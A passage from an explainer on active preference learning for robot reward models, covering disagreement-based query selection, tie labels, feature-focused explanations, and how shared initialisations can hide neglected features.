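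Hejna and Sadigh chose the pairs of clips on which three reward models disagreed most. This helped in some simulated tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference in others. But when real people compared the clips, the two often looked identical. They might differ only in small changes to the robot's joint positions, which a person can't judge reliably.

Hejna and Sadigh responded by letting people skip a question, adding more random pairs and training the robot for longer between sessions. With these changes, people didn't need to skip very often. But in a test where four people each gave 48 answers, the method's performance declined only once fewer than about 75% of a person's answers agreed with the true reward.

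Skipping a question may waste useful evidence. If the models disagree because of a joint angle that the person doesn't care about, the right label is a tie, which would push the weight on that angle towards zero, whereas a skip leaves it unchanged. Chen and colleagues let people call two recordings equally good, and Hejna and Sadigh's system could do the same. People would need to use the tie label only when they have no preference, because two clips can look alike and still differ in something important, such as how hard the robot presses.

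Telling people which feature a comparison tests can also help. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied a robot that first learns from demonstrations and then asks for comparisons. A person showing it how to carry coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. The robot identifies the neglected feature, shows two movements that differ in it, and tells the person to focus on it. In a user study, these explanations significantly improved the learned reward. But someone told to focus on speed may express a preference they would not otherwise have had.

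### When all the models agree

Disagreement between models can't reveal a feature that they all reward equally, as in the earlier case where every model had weights of (1, 1). This is likely when the models share an initialisation. If an engineer adapts several copies of that initialisation on slightly different samples of the new comparisons, and slowness never varies in those samples, every copy keeps the same weight on slowness and the system never requests a comparison that tests it. Models from separate rounds of meta-training could also agree, if the same feature is easiest to learn each time.

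This is an inference that none of these experiments tests. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) provides the closest evidence. It used disagreement among reward models to choose comparisons of text summaries and found no significant improvement. Disagreement was only weakly related to the models' errors, but the experiment doesn't show whether this was because the models shared a starting point.

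One way around the problem is to include a model with different weights, such as (2, 0), that fits the earlier tasks equally well. Its predictions would differ from the other models' on pairs in which success and slowness conflict, so the system would request a comparison of such a pair if one were available.

Merker and colleagues change the prior instead. They start with estimates from the demonstrations, keep those for features the person handled carefully, treat the weights of neglected features as completely uncertain, and hold the weights of features that seem irrelevant close to zero. A rule that picks the most informative question then automatically selects questions about the neglected features. In simulation, this method did up to 30.8% better than standard active preference learning when few questions were asked.

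In a meta-trained reward, the same change would mean giving a suspect weight a very wide prior, so that the new answers alone determine it. It is hard to know which weights to suspect. Merker and colleagues identify neglected features partly by how much they vary in the demonstrations. A feature that correlated with preference in every earlier task could look just as consistent as a real cause, and the system would then not treat its weight as suspect.
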